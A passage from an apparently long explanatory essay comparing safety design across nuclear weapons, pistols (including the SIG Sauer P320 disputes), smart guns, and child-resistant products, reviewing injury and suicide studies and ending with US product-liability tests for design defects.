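The weaklink also eases the conflict between "always" and "never". The military needs a weapon to work after normal handling, but it doesn't need the weapon to work after a crash or a fire, so a designer can let an accident ruin the bomb. Some conflict remains, because safety features can have drawbacks. A less sensitive conventional explosive makes accidents less dangerous, but it is heavier and bulkier, and according to the Department of Defense's handbook, some warheads cannot use it.

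### One in a million

In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee on nuclear weapons, set numerical limits on the probability of accidental nuclear detonation. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order approved in August, keeps those limits almost unchanged and adds one for cases where the conventional explosive is set off at a single point.

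| Situation | Highest permitted chance of a nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Normal storage, transport and handling | 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime |
| A crash, fire or other accident | 1 in a million per accident |
| Conventional explosive set off at one point | 1 in a million |

A nuclear detonation here means a nuclear explosion that releases more energy than four pounds of TNT. If 10,000 weapons each only just met the first limit, the chance that at least one would detonate in normal handling during its lifetime would be about 1 in 100,000.

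Showing that a weapon meets these limits is much harder. To be 95% confident that a part fails less than once in a million trials, engineers would need about three million tests without a failure. Wolfgang notes that this would require far more parts for testing than for the weapons. Designers therefore use two independent safety devices, each with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which takes only about 3,000 tests to show. If the devices fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But a fire can heat both at once, so in a fire the calculation relies on the weaklink.

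The accident record provides much weaker evidence. The United States has had 32 nuclear weapon accidents and no accidental nuclear detonation, and Leveson gives much of the credit to the three principles and to simple mechanical parts. But nearly all the accidents happened before weapons with the new safeguards entered service, and in several of them the bomb contained no capsule. Even if all 32 had been fair tests, the absence of detonations would be compatible with a true rate as high as 1 detonation in 11 accidents. Confidence in the one-in-a-million limit therefore has to come from the physics of barriers and melting points.

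Officials have sometimes taken too much reassurance from the absence of accidental detonations. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts reported that they could not calculate how unsafe the existing weapons would be in some accidents. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvement were acceptable because no accidental detonation had occurred.

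### Locks against people

A stronglink protects a bomb against lightning, but it does little to stop a person who has the bomb and knows how to arm it. A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming or launching the weapon. In June 1962, President Kennedy decided to fit PALs to all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces (The White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962).

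The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) writes that PALs are meant to stop enemy countries, terrorists, rogue American troops and America's own allies. He says the locks were originally introduced because of the allies. An allied pilot might be trained to deliver an American bomb and expected to do so in wartime, but he was not authorised to use it until the President released it. The lock therefore enforced a political decision about who could use the bomb and when.

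Coded locks can also prevent authorised use, since a crew cut off from headquarters might never receive the code. Bruce Blair (2015), a former missile launch officer, maintained that before 1977 the code for unlocking Minuteman missiles was eight zeroes, and that the crews knew it. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the original records. If Blair is right, the Air Force installed the lock but removed most of its protection against unauthorised launch.

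### Inside a pistol

In the U.S. Air Force's *The myth of the big red button*, an officer compares enabling a missile to cocking a single-action pistol, which a person must do before pulling the trigger. Many modern pistols, once loaded, need only the trigger pull to fire. The trigger releases a spring-driven hammer or striker, a pin hits the primer at the base of the cartridge, and the primer ignites the powder.

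A manual safety is a lever or button that blocks the trigger, the hammer or the catch that holds the hammer back. The owner must remember to switch it on, and then to switch it off under stress. A firing-pin block works automatically. It is a small spring-loaded plunger that sits in the pin's path until the trigger has moved most of the way back. If someone drops the pistol and the hammer slips, the plunger stops the pin before it reaches the primer. This is a small-scale form of isolation, and it barely affects the pistol's readiness.

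Pistols have no good equivalent of incompatibility. A stronglink needs a pattern that no accident is likely to produce, whereas a trigger needs only a few pounds of pressure over a short distance. The owner's finger can supply that, but so can a child's finger, a jacket toggle or a badly fitting holster. Some pistols have a small tab in the face of the trigger that must also be pressed, which keeps some sideways snags from firing the pistol. A heavier trigger would prevent more accidental shots but would also make the pistol harder to shoot accurately.

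The Sporting Arms and Ammunition Manufacturers' Institute (SAAMI) sets the US industry's voluntary standard for drop tests. Testers load the gun with an empty cartridge case that has a live primer and switch on the manual safety if there is one. They then drop the gun from four feet onto a rubber mat over concrete in each of six positions: muzzle down, muzzle up, upright, upside down and on each side. The gun fails if the primer goes off. In a separate test, they drop a cocked gun from one foot with its safety off. California has its own drop test, which is part of the state's legal definition of an unsafe handgun.

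A gun can pass a drop test in all six positions and still fire when it lands at an angle between them, as happened with one of the country's most popular pistols.

### The SIG Sauer P320

Court records show sales of more than 2.5 million P320s, according to WBUR (2024), and the US military uses versions called the M17 and M18. In August 2017 the retailer Omaha Outdoors showed that a P320 could fire if it landed on the back of its slide at a certain angle. The trigger was heavy enough to keep moving on impact and fire the gun. Like the Bunker Hill fire, this kind of drop was missing from the designers' tests. SIG Sauer replied that the pistol met US safety standards, but it offered owners a free upgrade with lighter trigger parts.

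The continuing dispute is about pistols that fire in a holster or during ordinary handling. Fortune (2024) reports that Philadelphia's transit agency replaced its P320 pistols after one fired in an officer's holster in 2019. Plaintiffs' lawyers point out that the military version has an external safety that the model sold to police departments and civilians lacks.

Juries have reached different conclusions:

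- **Georgia, June 2024.** A jury found SIG Sauer negligent, partly because the pistol had no trigger safety. It awarded Brian Lang $2.3 million, according to ASIS International. The company blamed his handling of the gun.
- **Philadelphia, November 2024.** A jury awarded $11 million to George Abrahams, whose holstered pistol fired in a zipped pocket as he went downstairs, according to ABC News' *Sig Sauer ordered to pay $11 million to Philadelphia man wounded*. It also found him partly at fault. A judge later struck out the punitive damages, which made up most of the award.
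- **Massachusetts, summer 2025.** A jury found the design defective but awarded a police officer nothing, because he had unreasonably used a pistol that he knew to be dangerous, according to Bearing Arms' *Sig's Terrible 2025 Just Got Worse After Court Decision* (2025).
- **Maine, August 2026.** A jury sided with the company against a detective who said his hands were not on the gun when it shot him in the leg, according to Insurance Journal's *Jury Finds No Gun Defect, Sides With Sig Sauer* (2026).

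SIG Sauer attributes verified incidents to poor handling, unsuitable holsters or objects reaching the trigger. SIG SAUER's *Georgia State Court Dismisses P320 Case* (2026) counts more than 20 dismissals, including one after a police officer admitted that the trigger had been pulled. SIG SAUER's *P320 Case Dismissed in Colorado Federal Court* (2026) reports that another plaintiff withdrew after the company showed that the pistol could not fire without a trigger pull. Some of the dismissals are weak evidence about the design. In July 2026, for example, an appeals court ended a class action whose plaintiff had never had a problem with his pistol, as SIG SAUER's *Federal Court of Appeals Orders Dismissal of P320 Class Action Lawsuit* (2026) acknowledges.

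Two investigations outside the courts produced mixed evidence about the safety of SIG Sauer's M18 pistol. In 2024 an FBI laboratory examined a Michigan State Police M18 after a reported holster discharge and found that ordinary movements might defeat its internal safety. SIG Sauer replied that later FBI tests had not reproduced the problem. In July 2025 an airman died at a base in Wyoming, reportedly when an M18 fired in its holster, and an Air Force command stopped using the pistol. Investigators later concluded that a colleague had pointed the gun at him and asked witnesses to blame the holster. At least one report of a holster discharge was therefore false, but others may be true.

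In the Philadelphia case, Abrahams did not deny that the trigger had moved. SIG Sauer stressed that it had moved under at least seven pounds of force, according to The Firearm Blog's *$11 Million Verdict In P320 Lawsuit, SIG Sauer Plans To Appeal*. To the company, a trigger pull shows that the pistol worked properly. Its critics reply that a pistol should not fire because something in a pocket pressed the trigger. On the controlled-use account they have a point, because the user did not mean to fire. But any pistol can snag, so the critics still need to show that the P320 fires this way more often than similar pistols do.

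The best evidence would come from comparing accidental discharges per pistol in police forces that use the P320 with those in forces that use other models. Abrahams's lawyer, Robert Zimmerman, has filed more than 100 similar suits, according to Connecticut Public (2024). A hundred discharges among 2.5 million pistols would be 1 in 25,000. Testers could examine thousands of sound-looking guns without finding a fault that rare, so tests on a few guns cannot replace the comparison.

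### Handling rules

Shooting instructors don't rely on mechanisms alone. Most teach some version of four rules popularised by Jeff Cooper, a former US Marine officer:

1. Treat every gun as if it were loaded.
2. Never point a gun at anything you are not willing to destroy.
3. Keep your finger off the trigger until your sights are on the target.
4. Be sure of your target and what is behind it.

The rules back each other up. Someone who wrongly believes a pistol is empty and pulls the trigger will hit the floor rather than a person if the muzzle is pointing down. If a shooter broke the second and third rules independently, each once in 100 handlings, he would break both together once in 10,000. In practice, a shooter who is tired, drunk or showing off is likely to break both at once, just as a fire can damage two stronglinks. The fourth rule is meant to prevent cases such as a man firing at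 an unidentified shape in his hallway.

Nuclear weapon crews follow a stricter version of this idea. Under the two-person rule, at least two qualified people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to recognise a mistake or an unauthorised act by the other. Gun owners usually have no one to check them. They also can't follow the second rule of gun safety perfectly while carrying a pistol, because a holstered gun often points at the wearer's leg or foot. They therefore depend more on the gun's mechanism, which is partly why the P320 cases matter.

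### Smart guns

A smart gun adds a lock like a PAL to a pistol, but the lock has to recognise the user in an instant. Some designs look for an object the owner wears. The Armatix iP1, a German .22 pistol that reached the US market in 2014, fired only when it was close to a matching radio wristwatch. Other designs, such as Biofire's, recognise the owner's body, and sensors in the Biofire grip then keep the pistol unlocked while the user holds it. Researchers at the New Jersey Institute of Technology tried to identify people by how they squeeze the grip as they fire.

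Every such lock can wrongly reject its owner or accept a stranger. In the mid-2000s the New Jersey researchers reported that their prototype recognised authorised users about 90% of the time. For someone under attack, a one in ten chance of rejection would be far worse than the ordinary risk of a jam. Biofire's pistol accepts either of two signs of identity, which makes rejecting the owner less likely. If a fingerprint reader and a face scanner each independently rejected the owner once in 20 attempts, both would reject the owner once in 400. But a stranger would have two chances to be accepted, and an owner with wet hands in a dark room might fail both tests.

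The iP1 was prone to the other kind of error. In 2017 a hacker known as Plore fired one without the watch by holding about $15 worth of magnets beside it. He also used a radio transmitter to stop the pistol from firing for its owner. A lock with these weaknesses would still stop a toddler, but not a thief who knew about the magnets.

Objections about reliability have influenced official standards. In 2016 the US Justice Department published specifications for police smart pistols, which required a pistol to remain able to fire if its security device malfunctioned. A nuclear weaklink, by contrast, is designed to leave the weapon unable to detonate when it fails. The difference makes sense, because one accidental nuclear detonation could destroy a city, while an officer whose pistol won't fire may die. The pistol requirement also means that a thief who breaks the security device in the right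 way may get a working gun.

Much of the opposition to smart guns in the United States was to making them mandatory. A 2002 New Jersey law barred dealers in the state from selling any other new handguns, starting three years after smart guns went on sale anywhere in the country. It exempted police weapons, which critics took as a sign that legislators didn't trust the technology either. Supporters hoped that a guaranteed market would encourage manufacturers, but the law gave New Jersey gun owners a reason to stop the first smart gun from being sold anywhere in the country. When Andy Raymond, a Maryland dealer, announced in 2014 that he would sell the iP1, a smart gun, he received death threats and backed down. A shop in California also faced an angry backlash.

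New Jersey's attorney general decided later that year that the iP1 did not meet the law's definition, so the countdown to the mandate never started. In 2019 the state replaced the mandate with a requirement that dealers stock at least one smart gun once a model is approved. The episode doesn't show how many people would have bought smart guns without the law, since the early models were also expensive and unproven.

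### After the command

The strict limits on nuclear detonation apply only until the weapon receives the signals that enable it. After that, a detonation counts as success, and engineers make it as certain as they can. If the crew over Goldsboro had closed the last switch on the President's orders, the bomb would have met its specification, with the same blast and fallout as in an accident. The President has sole authority to order the use of US nuclear weapons, and no stronglink or code can test whether an order is wise. Even a perfect smart gun can't test whether its authorized user's decision to fire is wise.

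Engineers have therefore achieved a high standard of controlled use, at least for modern nuclear weapons, without making authorised use any less destructive. The limits on authorised use come from law, politics and the judgement of whoever gives the command.

Some nuclear safety measures also reduced the hazard itself. A bomb without its capsule could not produce a nuclear explosion, whoever had it. In 1968, after the Thule crash, the United States stopped flying armed bombers on routine airborne alert, so a wing failure like the one over Goldsboro could no longer drop a hydrogen bomb from one of these patrols.

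## What injury studies show about guns and household products

No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, so nobody can count how many detonations the safeguards prevented. But guns, cigarette lighters and medicines injure enough people that researchers can check whether injuries fell after someone redesigned the product, locked it away or trained its users.

### How Americans die from gunshots

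In 2024, 44,447 people in the United States died from gun injuries. *What the data says about gun deaths in the U.S.* (Gramlich, 2026) breaks this total down using death certificates collected by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| Cause | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 27,593 | 62.1% |
| Homicide | 15,364 | 34.6% |
| Shooting involving law enforcement | 636 | 1.4% |
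| Accident | 450 | 1.0% |
| Undetermined | 404 | 0.9% |

A pistol that never fired unless its user meant it to would therefore prevent at most about 1% of these deaths. It would not prevent every accident, since some shooters mean to fire but misjudge the target. The true number of accidents is probably higher than recorded, because some coroners record a homicide whenever one person shoots another, even if the shooter was a toddler. But doubling the number would raise the share to only about 2%. Accidents make up a larger share of nonfatal gunshot injuries.

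A lock that recognises its owner could prevent more. Most young people who kill themselves with a gun use one that belongs to a relative, and the lock would stop them from firing it. It might also prevent some homicides committed with stolen guns. *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes* (Mariel Alper and Lauren Glaze, 2019), a US Justice Department survey of prisoners, found that among those who had a gun during their offence, about 6% had stolen it and 43% had got it on the street or from the underground market. Many of the street guns had presumably been stolen at some point, though the survey can't show how many. But most people who die by gun suicide are adults, and many of them own the gun, so the lock would let them fire. Preventing those deaths would require reducing owners' access to working guns.

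### Handgun owners in California

*Handgun ownership and suicide in California* (Studdert et al., 2020) tested whether owning a handgun raises the risk of suicide. The researchers linked California's voter rolls to the state's records of gun transfers and deaths. They followed 26.3 million adults with no earlier handgun on record for an average of 6.9 years between 2004 and 2016, and 676,425 of them acquired a handgun. The researchers compared owners with non-owners in the same neighbourhoods, adjusting for age, sex, race and ownership of rifles or shotguns.

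| Owners' rate as a multiple of non-owners' | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide by gun | 7.8 | 35.2 |
| Suicide by other methods | 0.64 | 1.01 |
| All suicides | 3.3 | 7.2 |

The ratio of 35 for women is high partly because women without handguns very rarely shoot themselves. Female owners had a lower rate of gun suicide than male owners, about 35 per 100,000 a year compared with 44.

One possible explanation is that some people may buy a handgun because they already intend to kill themselves. Some clearly did, since in roughly the first three weeks after California's ten-day waiting period, new owners killed themselves with guns at about 100 times the rate of non-owners. However, 52% of the owners' gun suicides came more than a year after the purchase, and few people who buy a gun for that purpose would wait so long. The association was much weaker in the long term, when owners' rate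 of gun suicide was 5.4 times that of non-owners in the second and third years, 1.6 times in years four to six, and 2.6 times after that.

Owners might also differ from non-owners in ways the records don't show, such as drinking or mental illness. Studdert's team could not measure these directly, so it looked at deaths from alcoholic liver disease and lung cancer, which are more common among drinkers and smokers. Owners had slightly lower rates of both. They had a higher rate of death from endocarditis, a heart infection linked to injecting drugs, but the estimate was too imprecise to be informative. The team also calculated that a hidden trait could account for the whole result only if it raised the risk of suicide about sixfold and was about six times as common among owners. Earlier national surveys had found similar rates of depression and suicidal thoughts in people with and without guns.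 This evidence is about as strong as an observational study can provide. Access to a handgun probably causes some suicides, but the study doesn't show that it accounts for all of the threefold difference among men.

### Would people use another method?

In California, before adjustment, male gun owners had 38 more gun suicides a year per 100,000 than male non-owners, and about 3 fewer suicides by other methods. The second difference is some sign that men without guns use other methods instead. But substitution on that scale would offset only about a twelfth of the difference in gun suicides, too little to make the two groups' total suicide rates similar.

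This is probably because other common methods are much less deadly. *Carrying Firearms and Suicide Risk Among Adolescents*, a 2026 paper, reports that more than 90% of suicide attempts with guns are fatal, compared with less than 3% of attempts by drug ingestion. It also reports that most people go from thinking about suicide to attempting it in under an hour. Most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide, so a delay or a less lethal method can save a life.

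Britain's switch to less poisonous household gas provided a larger test. British homes used to burn coal gas, which contained a lot of carbon monoxide and was the country's most common means of suicide. The gas industry replaced it during the 1960s and 1970s, mainly because the new gas was cheaper. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that gas suicides in England and Wales fell from 2,368 in 1963 to 23 in 1975, while suicides by all methods fell from 5,714 to 3,693. Suicides by other methods therefore rose by 324, about one-seventh of the fall in gas suicides. Comparing two years can't rule out other causes, but suicide was rising in much of Europe at the time.

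Removing carbon monoxide from household gas is a good example of inherent safety, because people didn't need the carbon monoxide for cooking. A gun owner can't remove the hazard and still have a working gun. In 2006 the Israeli army made something closer to a change in storage, keeping the same rifles but stopping many soldiers from taking them home at weekends. Gad Lubin and colleagues (2010) reported that suicides fell from an average of 28 a year to about 16, mostly because fewer soldiers shot themselves at weekends. Weekday suicides barely changed, which makes a general improvement in soldiers' mental health a less likely explanation, although the numbers are small.

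### Child-access laws

American states have tried something similar for children. Child-access prevention laws penalise adults who store a gun where a child can get it, and some require a lock. *The Science of Gun Policy*, a review by the research organisation RAND, covers these laws. Its fifth and final scheduled edition, published in January, draws on 207 studies of 18 types of policy (RAND, 2026).

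*What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that the review gives its highest rating, "supportive", to the evidence that these laws reduce gun suicides, accidental shootings and gun homicides among young people. Rosanna Smart, who co-directs the project, told Governing that the rating means a relatively large number of studies had consistent and precise findings. The rating therefore describes confidence that an effect exists, and a law with a small effect can receive it.

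RAND's *Firearm Use and Storage Restrictions Associated with Reduction in Firearm Deaths* (2020) estimated that child-access laws reduce gun deaths by 6%, with a 97% chance that they reduce deaths at all. A later analysis of six kinds of state law, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, found that the effects of individual policies were generally small and quite uncertain. Child-access laws were again the most likely to reduce deaths.

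The wording of gun storage laws seems to matter. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Using laws to prevent firearm fatalities* summarises a 2020 study by Azad and colleagues of children up to 14. States that punished negligent storage had 13% fewer child gun deaths than expected, while laws that punished only reckless storage made no apparent difference. The strictest negligence laws were associated with a 59% fall in accidental deaths.

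The exact figures may not be reliable. If a law works by keeping guns from children, it should reduce children's gun suicides but have little effect on suicides by other methods. MacAllister, Miller and Swanson (2025), in *The effect of child access prevention laws on adolescent suicide*, point out that recent studies found apparent reductions of similar size in adolescents' suicides without guns and in adults' gun suicides. This may mean that states passing these laws were already improving in other ways. The adult result is weaker evidence of this, since locking a gun away from a child also slows a parent's access to it. It is much harder to explain how gun locks could reduce suicides by other methods, such as hanging.

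The homicide results raise a similar doubt. Azad's team found that children's gun homicides fell by 15%, suicides by 12% and accidents by 13%. Adults commit many of the killings of young children, and a storage law does little to keep an adult from a gun, so one would expect a smaller effect on homicides than on accidents. HealthDay's *Restrictive gun laws can protect children against suicide* reports on a study by Krista Haines of Duke University and her colleagues, who compared 36 state laws using data on more than 17,000 child gun deaths from 2009 to 2020. None of the laws seemed to reduce homicides of children. This conflicts with RAND's rating, and the evidence on suicides and accidents looks more secure than that on homicides.

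Older studies give mixed support for child access prevention laws. One early study estimated that the laws cut accidental gun deaths among children by 23%, and *Reexamining the association between child access prevention gun laws and unintentional shooting* (2000) tested whether the effect was consistent across states. *The effect of child access prevention laws on unintentional child firearm fatalities* (2006) covered 1979 to 2000 and found statistically significant falls only in Florida and California after adjusting for gun ownership and wider trends. By contrast, *The Effect of Child Access Prevention Laws on Non-Fatal Gun Injuries* used hospital records from 1988 to 2001 and found substantial reductions among both children and adults. Nonfatal injuries far outnumber deaths, which makes a real effect easier to detect.

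Part of the difficulty is that the United States has only 50 states, which leaves researchers with little variation to study, as RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* explains. Some researchers compare a state that changed its law with a blend of states that had similar trends before the change. A review of such studies, *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, found compelling evidence only for laws that require a licence to buy a gun. The effects of other laws varied by study and place.

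Oliphant, Degli Esposti and colleagues (2026), in *Child access prevention laws and firearm storage in the US*, describe it as unclear even whether the laws change how owners store guns at home. If owners in states with strict laws store their guns no differently from other owners, it will be hard to credit the laws with the fall in deaths.

### Children who find a gun

The alternative to locking a gun away from children is to teach them to leave it alone. In *Seeing Is Believing*, Geoffrey Jackman and colleagues (2001) tested whether boys who had been taught this would leave a gun alone. They left 64 boys aged 8 to 12, in groups of two or three, in a room with a one-way mirror. Two water pistols and a real .380 handgun were hidden in drawers. The handgun was unloaded, and a transmitter inside it signalled whenever someone pulled the trigger hard enough to fire.

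Within 15 minutes, 21 of the 29 groups had found the handgun. In those groups, 30 of the 48 boys handled it and 16 pulled the trigger. About half of the boys who found it thought it was a toy or weren't sure it was real. More than 90% of those who handled it said they had received some gun safety instruction. Boys whose parents thought they had little interest in guns were as likely to handle it as the others.

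The study is worrying, but it doesn't show that instruction fails, because the boys had received different amounts and kinds of instruction and there was no untrained group for comparison. Marjorie Hardy made that comparison in *Teaching Firearm Safety to Children* (2002), with 70 children aged four to seven, some of whom took a week-long programme. When the children were later observed in pairs, about half of the pairs played with a real pistol, and the trained children did no better than the rest.

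Michael Himle and colleagues (2004) compared two ways of teaching gun safety to 31 children aged four or five. One was the NRA's Eddie Eagle programme, which teaches children not to touch a gun and to tell an adult. The other was a course in which children rehearsed those steps. The children learned to repeat the rules, but neither method reliably got them to follow the rules when they found a gun and thought nobody was watching. The same research group had better results when a trainer staged a discovery, stepped in if the child made a mistake and had the child practise on the spot. That method is promising, but the studies of it are very small. A 2025 review, *Firearm injury and young children*, lists two recent ones with five children each and one with 18 parent-child pairs.

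The best evidence for training comes from a larger randomised trial with older children. Sophie Kjærvik and Brad Bushman (2023) assigned 226 children aged 8 to 12 to watch a one-minute video about either gun safety or car safety. A uniformed police chief presented both. A week later the children played in pairs in a room where the researchers had hidden two disabled handguns.

| | Gun safety video | Car safety video |
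|---|---|---|
| Told an adult about the gun | 34% | 11% |
| Touched it | 39% | 67% |
| Pulled the trigger | 9% | 30% |

Each child was assigned a video at random, so the video almost certainly caused the difference. But nearly two in five children still touched the gun after watching the gun-safety video, and nobody knows how they would have behaved a year later, since the effect of a one-minute lesson may fade. In an earlier trial, *Effect of Exposure to Gun Violence in Video Games*, playing a violent game made children more likely to touch a real handgun, though some of the other differences were not statistically significant.

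All these experiments measure what children do with a gun that can't hurt them. A trial that measured injuries would need a very large number of children, because accidental deaths are so rare. *Study protocol* (Schwebel, Long and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised trial of ShootSafe, a website that teaches children to hunt and shoot safely and to control their impulses. ShootSafe is closer to the hunter education Yamane praised, since it prepares children to use guns.

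Training for adults is even harder to judge. *Firearm Training and Storage* (David Hemenway and colleagues, 1995), a survey of 800 gun owners, found that those with formal training were more likely to keep a gun loaded and unlocked. The training may not have caused this, because people who own a gun for protection may be more likely both to take a course and to keep the gun ready.

### Defensive gun use

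Many owners want a gun within reach mainly for protection. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey cited in RAND's *Improving Gun Policy Science*, 72% of owners called protection a major reason for owning a gun. RAND adds that rigorous studies of how gun laws affect people's ability to defend themselves are rare, so owners may resist even child-access laws that work. The missing evidence concerns *P*, the term in the expected-harm sum for injuries that guns prevent.

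Estimates of how often Americans use guns in self-defence range from 108,000 to 2.5 million times a year, according to *Defensive Gun Uses*. The low figure comes from the government's large National Crime Victimization Survey, and the high one from smaller telephone surveys. In 2005 a National Academies panel attributed the gap largely to problems in defining and measuring defensive gun use. It also noted that even the lowest estimate meant hundreds of defensive uses a day.

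In the government survey, interviewers ask about self-defence only if people first say that someone committed a crime against them. This leaves out a man who showed his pistol to a stranger in a car park and never thought of himself as a victim. In the telephone surveys, interviewers ask everyone, so the results can include him, but they may also include a man who started the confrontation. In the survey by the criminologists Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz that produced the 2.5 million figure, about 1.3% of nearly 5,000 adults reported a defensive gun use in the past year.

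When an event is this rare, a few wrong answers can make an estimate far too high. Suppose that 5 people in a survey of 5,000 really used a gun in self-defence last year, and that 1% of the others wrongly say they did, perhaps because they are remembering an incident from three years ago. The survey will count about 55 cases, eleven times the true number. People who fail to report a real case can't offset this error, because there are only 5 real cases to miss. Kleck has replied that many people hide real cases from a government interviewer, particularly if they were carrying the gun illegally. Both criticisms are reasonable, so the high estimates are probably much too high, and the government's figure may well be too low.

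Even a perfect count would not show how many injuries guns prevented. Hemenway and Sara Solnick (2015), in *The Epidemiology of Self-Defense Gun Use*, used the government survey to study about 14,000 crimes in which the victim was present. Victims used a gun in 127 of them. About 4.1% were injured after using it, compared with 4.2% after taking any protective action. People may use guns in more dangerous situations, in which case similar injury rates would suggest that the guns helped. With only 127 cases, one or two more injuries would also have changed the percentage noticeably. And the survey can't count attackers who stayed away because they thought a householder might be armed. For now, any precise value for *P* is therefore mostly a guess.

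### Lighters and medicine caps

Household products are easier to study than guns, partly because people don't buy products like lighters for self-defense. In the early 1990s, American children under five who played with lighters started more than 5,000 house fires a year, which killed about 150 people. Since July 1994, federal rules have required disposable lighters to be child-resistant. In the official test, at least 85% of a panel of children aged about three and a half to four must fail to light one.

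Linda Smith, Michael Greene and Harpreet Singh (2002) studied the effect of requiring child-resistant lighters for the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which wrote the rule. Because declining smoking and the spread of smoke alarms could also have affected the number of fires, they compared children under five with older children, who can often work child-resistant lighters. Children under five started 71% of the fires that children caused with lighters before the rule and 48% afterwards. The researchers estimated that the rule had cut fires started by the younger group by 58%, and that it prevented 3,300 fires and 100 deaths in 1998 alone.

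This is good evidence that the new lighters caused the drop. A general decline in smoking would have reduced fires by both age groups, so it could not easily explain why the younger group's share fell. If the new lighters also kept some older children from starting fires, the true effect was larger than 58%. A campaign that made only the parents of toddlers more careful could still account for part of the drop.

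US rules had earlier required child-resistant caps for aspirin, from 1972, and for most oral prescription drugs, from 1974. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the same agency, estimated in 1996 that the caps on prescription drugs had reduced deaths from these drugs among children under five by up to 45%, or about 460 deaths between 1974 and 1992. In *The Effectiveness of Child-Resistant Packaging for Aspirin* (2002), he estimated a 34% reduction for aspirin, or about 90 deaths by 1990. Aspirin deaths were already falling before 1972, partly because manufacturers had limited bottles of children's aspirin to 36 tablets, so Rodgers had to estimate how far they would have fallen without the caps. The smaller bottles reduced the hazard itself, because a child who opened one had fewer tablets to swallow.

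The economist W. Kip Viscusi (1984) disputed the benefit of the caps in *The Lulling Effect*, finding no fall in aspirin poisonings beyond the existing trend. Bottles with safety caps were involved in 40% of aspirin poisonings in 1972 and 73% in 1978, and the share of poisonings from bottles left open rose from 41% to 49%. Poisonings from other painkillers, which were not yet required to have the caps, went up. Viscusi concluded that the caps had made parents careless with all their medicines, causing about 3,500 extra poisonings a year. Economists use the term "risk compensation" for people taking less care when they feel better protected.

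If a child-resistant cap stops 85% of the children who get hold of a bottle, parents would have to leave bottles within reach nearly seven times as often to cancel the benefit, which seems unlikely. But carelessness could do harm more easily than this calculation implies, because a cap doesn't work if someone leaves it off, and it doesn't keep children out of nearby painkillers that have no such cap.

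Some of Viscusi's figures have other explanations. Manufacturers were allowed to sell one size of aspirin bottle without a safety cap, for households without small children. If parents of toddlers increasingly chose the capped bottles, those bottles would be involved in more poisonings even if the caps worked well. Sales of acetaminophen, the main rival to aspirin, also grew quickly in the 1970s, which would have put more of it within children's reach. Rodgers counted deaths, whereas Viscusi counted poisonings, most of which are minor. A cap that slows a child down might prevent the worst poisonings without preventing minor ones.

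The open bottles are harder to explain away, but carelessness may not be the cause. Many adults, particularly those with arthritis, found the caps so hard to open that they left them off. The Commission responded in 1995 by requiring manufacturers to test caps on adults aged 50 to 70 as well as on children. Easier caps should have helped if the old ones were too stiff, but they would not have solved the problem if Viscusi is right about lulling.

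Child-resistant lighters and caps succeeded because they only had to stop small children. They don't remove the hazard, and an adult can still burn down a house with a child-resistant lighter. A gun lock that worked as well against toddlers would be worth having, but it would prevent only a small fraction of the 44,447 gun deaths. Owners might also trust the lock enough to leave a loaded pistol on the bedside table. Too few smart guns are in use for anyone to have measured whether owners do this.

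## How the law treats products that are dangerous when they work

When an injured person sues a manufacturer, judges have to define "safe" to decide which harms the maker should pay for. Legislators make the same choice when they write a product-safety law. American courts and legislatures have made this choice about guns many times, and have usually adopted something close to the controlled-use account.

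### Two tests for a design defect

*Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces how American law came to hold manufacturers responsible for their products. In the 19th century, an injured person could usually sue only the business that had sold them the product. Early in the 20th century, courts began to let people sue a careless manufacturer directly. By the 1960s, many courts had adopted strict liability, under which the maker of a defective product pays for the harm even if it took all reasonable care.

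Most of the early cases involved manufacturing defects, such as a hairline crack that made a Coca-Cola bottle explode. These defects are easy to recognise because the faulty product differs from its blueprint. A design defect is harder to identify because every unit matches the blueprint, and the complaint is about the blueprint itself.

Courts use two main tests for design defects:

- **Consumer expectations.** A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or foreseeable way.
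- **Risk against utility.** A design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits.

A design is defective in California if it fails either test, under the 1978 decision *Barker v. Lull*. Most American courts now use some form of the second test for designs, according to Sharkey. Some also require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

For example, a magazine disconnect stops a pistol from firing while its magazine is out, even if a round is still in the chamber. Suppose the part would add $5 to the cost of each of 200,000 pistols, or $1 million in all, and would prevent two accidental deaths. A jury would probably decide that the maker should have fitted it. The maker could reply that the part also makes owners less safe in one way, because they can't fire while changing magazines.

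The two tests can lead to different results for a pistol that fires as its user intends. It passes the first, because anyone who buys a pistol expects it to fire a bullet that can kill. Under the second, a jury could in principle weigh all the shootings against the value of sport and self-defence, but courts have nearly always refused to let juries do so. The outcome would depend heavily on the number of injuries that guns prevent, which nobody knows.

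### A category of gun that should not be sold

Olen Kelley was working in a Maryland grocery store when a robber shot him in the chest with a small Rohm revolver. He sued the manufacturer, and a federal court asked Maryland's highest court whether the company could be liable. In *Kelley v. R.G. Industries, Inc.* (1985), Judge John Eldridge answered that it could not be liable under the existing tests. He compared the revolver to a car. A car is defective if its petrol tank explodes in a rear-end collision, but not because a driver runs down pedestrians with it. Similarly, a gun would be defective if a weak part made it fire unexpectedly, but not because a robber could shoot someone with it.

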